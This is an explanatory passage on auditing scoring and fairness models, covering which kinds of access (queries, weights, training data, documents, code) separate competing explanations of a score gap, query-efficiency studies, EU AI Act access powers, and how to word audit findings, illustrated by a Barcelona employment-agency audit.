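Auditors and companies often negotiate over "black-box" or "white-box" access, but people use these labels differently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to a model's internals, such as its weights, and puts code, documents and data under "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. An auditor who negotiates for white-box access could therefore get a model's weights and still have no way to check whether its training data is thin. It is safer for auditors to name the records they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several that would help to explain a gap, such as training procedures, design decisions and the history of earlier versions.

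The table shows what each kind of access adds in the example with three age bands.

| Access | New evidence | What it can separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed records | Scores and outcomes of real people | World D from the others |
| Queries | Scores for invented people | Nothing among A, B and C |
| Training data | The number of people in each band and their outcomes | A from B and C |
| Documents | The developer's decisions and reasons | B from A and C |
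| Scoring code | The formula as it runs | Nothing among A, B and C |
| Fitting code | How the developer arrived at the formula | A, B and C from one another |

The two kinds of source code are easy to confuse. The scoring program could contain the same three numbers in Worlds A, B and C, so reading all of it would not help an auditor learn where the numbers came from.

Queries are more useful in real audits than in this example, where the file already shows the score for every age band. Three studies from 2026 suggest roughly how many queries an auditor needs and how much those queries reveal.

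In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between two groups in how well a language model ranks their texts. Their method trains two surrogates that must both match every score seen so far to within 0.01. One makes the group difference as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The method then queries the texts on which the surrogates disagree most, which narrows the range of possible differences. On a hate-speech model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true difference, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. On GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations, it needed 340 instead of 1,748.

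An ordinary surrogate needed more queries. When Hartmann and colleagues trained one to copy the hate-speech model's scores, it reproduced the difference between the groups only after about 500 to 750 queries. Before that, it often had the direction right and the size badly wrong. An auditor with a budget of 200 queries might therefore report from such a surrogate which group a model favours, but should not report by how much. (These models read text, so a score with six inputs may need far fewer queries.)

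Measuring a difference also takes less information than identifying the model behind it. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) designed queries that compare people from different groups and reveal only whom the model favours. They obtained accurate fairness estimates while several possible models still fitted all the answers. They measure the information an audit reveals as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the number of possible models at the start and the number that still fit. Going from 1,000 models to 20 reveals 5.64 bits. The remaining uncertainty helps a company protect its formula, but an auditor looking for a cause would still have 20 formulas to explain.

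Access to a model's internals adds little to this kind of measurement. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how accurately an automated auditor could estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers reason that a difference between average outputs is already visible in the outputs. Similarly, on Liu and Yang's two clean neural networks, Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.951 when Astra could read the weights and 0.947 when it could only send queries.

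Internals matter more if the company might cheat. In another of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they sent. Auditors with a fixed file can run a simple check by submitting the people in the file as queries and comparing the answers with the recorded scores. A mismatch could mean that the company cheated or that it has updated the model.

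Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or documents, although they suggest researchers could do so with the same method. Those are the records that distinguish Worlds A, B and C, so no one has yet measured how much the most useful kinds of access help explain a gap.

The EU's AI Act sets an order of access much like the one recommended here. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems can get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where they need it for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An authority that wants the fitting code for a score like the one in the example could argue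 that the data and documents were not enough to rule out either of two explanations. Only public authorities have these powers, so journalists and researchers cannot use them.

Auditors may also be limited to a short list of questions. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of a security incident at OpenAI, in which three researchers had six days at the company's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. Auditors with such limits need to rank the explanations before the visit, so that they don't use a question on something they could have learned from the file.

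### Wording the finding

Government auditors have long separated what they found from why it happened. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training guide, divides a finding into criteria (what should be the case), condition (what is the case), effect and cause. An auditor of a scoring model can often establish the first three without knowing the cause. For example, the average score in each age band should match that band's outcome rate. In the middle band, the average score is 0.40 and the rate is 0.30, so for every 1,000 people in that band, the score predicts 100 more re-offenders than there are.

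When reporting on the cause, the auditor can list the explanations that the evidence excludes, those that remain, and the test that would distinguish between the remaining ones. For the example with three age bands, the report might read as follows, assuming 10,000 people in the middle band and the evidence from the Bayesian ranking.

| Part of the report | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | The average score in the middle age band is 0.10 higher than the re-offending rate (95% interval 0.09 to 0.11). |
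| Excluded | A hidden input whose value differs within an age band, because everyone in a band has the same score. Too few training records, because the developer trained the score on 1,500 people per band. |
| Remaining | A straight line fitted to age, or equal steps that the developer chose. Less likely, a hidden input that is the same for everyone in a band. |
| Test needed | The code or notes that show how the developer set the age points. |

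By contrast, "The developer chose to exaggerate the risk of middle-aged people" states an explanation with a probability of 0.32 and adds a motive without evidence. "Several factors may contribute to the difference, and further research is needed" is safe but useless, because it would be true of almost any gap and leaves the developer nothing to disprove and the next auditor nothing to test. "Consistent with" also needs care, because the evidence is consistent with every remaining explanation.

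*Requirements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, says auditors need enough evidence to "persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable". If an auditor reported that the developer had chosen the steps, such a person would ask how the auditor ruled out a fitted line. Under the standards, auditors who rely on information from the organisation they are auditing should also find out what its officials did to check it. A developer's statement that it had 1,500 people per band should therefore come with the counts, the date and the version of the model.

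In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports an audit that mostly follows this approach. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates, and its staff then draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. The difference could come from the pool of candidates, the platform's filtering or the staff's judgement, and Galdón-Clavell declines to say how much each contributed.

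According to the audit, missing information prevents an answer. The data contain no qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. Staff did not record their search terms, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. A later auditor could ask for each of these missing items. Galdón-Clavell expects the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to apply from December 2027. If TalentClue counts as such a system, a national authority may then be able to demand its documentation.

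Galdón-Clavell also grades the findings. "Robust" findings have more than 100,000 records, hold up within subgroups and are highly significant. "Indicative" ones have small groups or other explanations that the audit could not rule out. For instance, the agency shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% of men. This finding is indicative because there were only 285 records for non-binary candidates. The grades describe how sure the auditor is that a difference exists, so even a robust finding can have an unknown cause.

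One heading in the audit is worded less carefully. The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and the heading calls this "structural exclusion of older adults". The text below it lists other possibilities, including a data-preparation rule that removed older people. A count of exactly zero in such a large file makes such a rule quite plausible. A better heading would be "No records for people aged 55 and over", followed by a request for the rules used to prepare the data.
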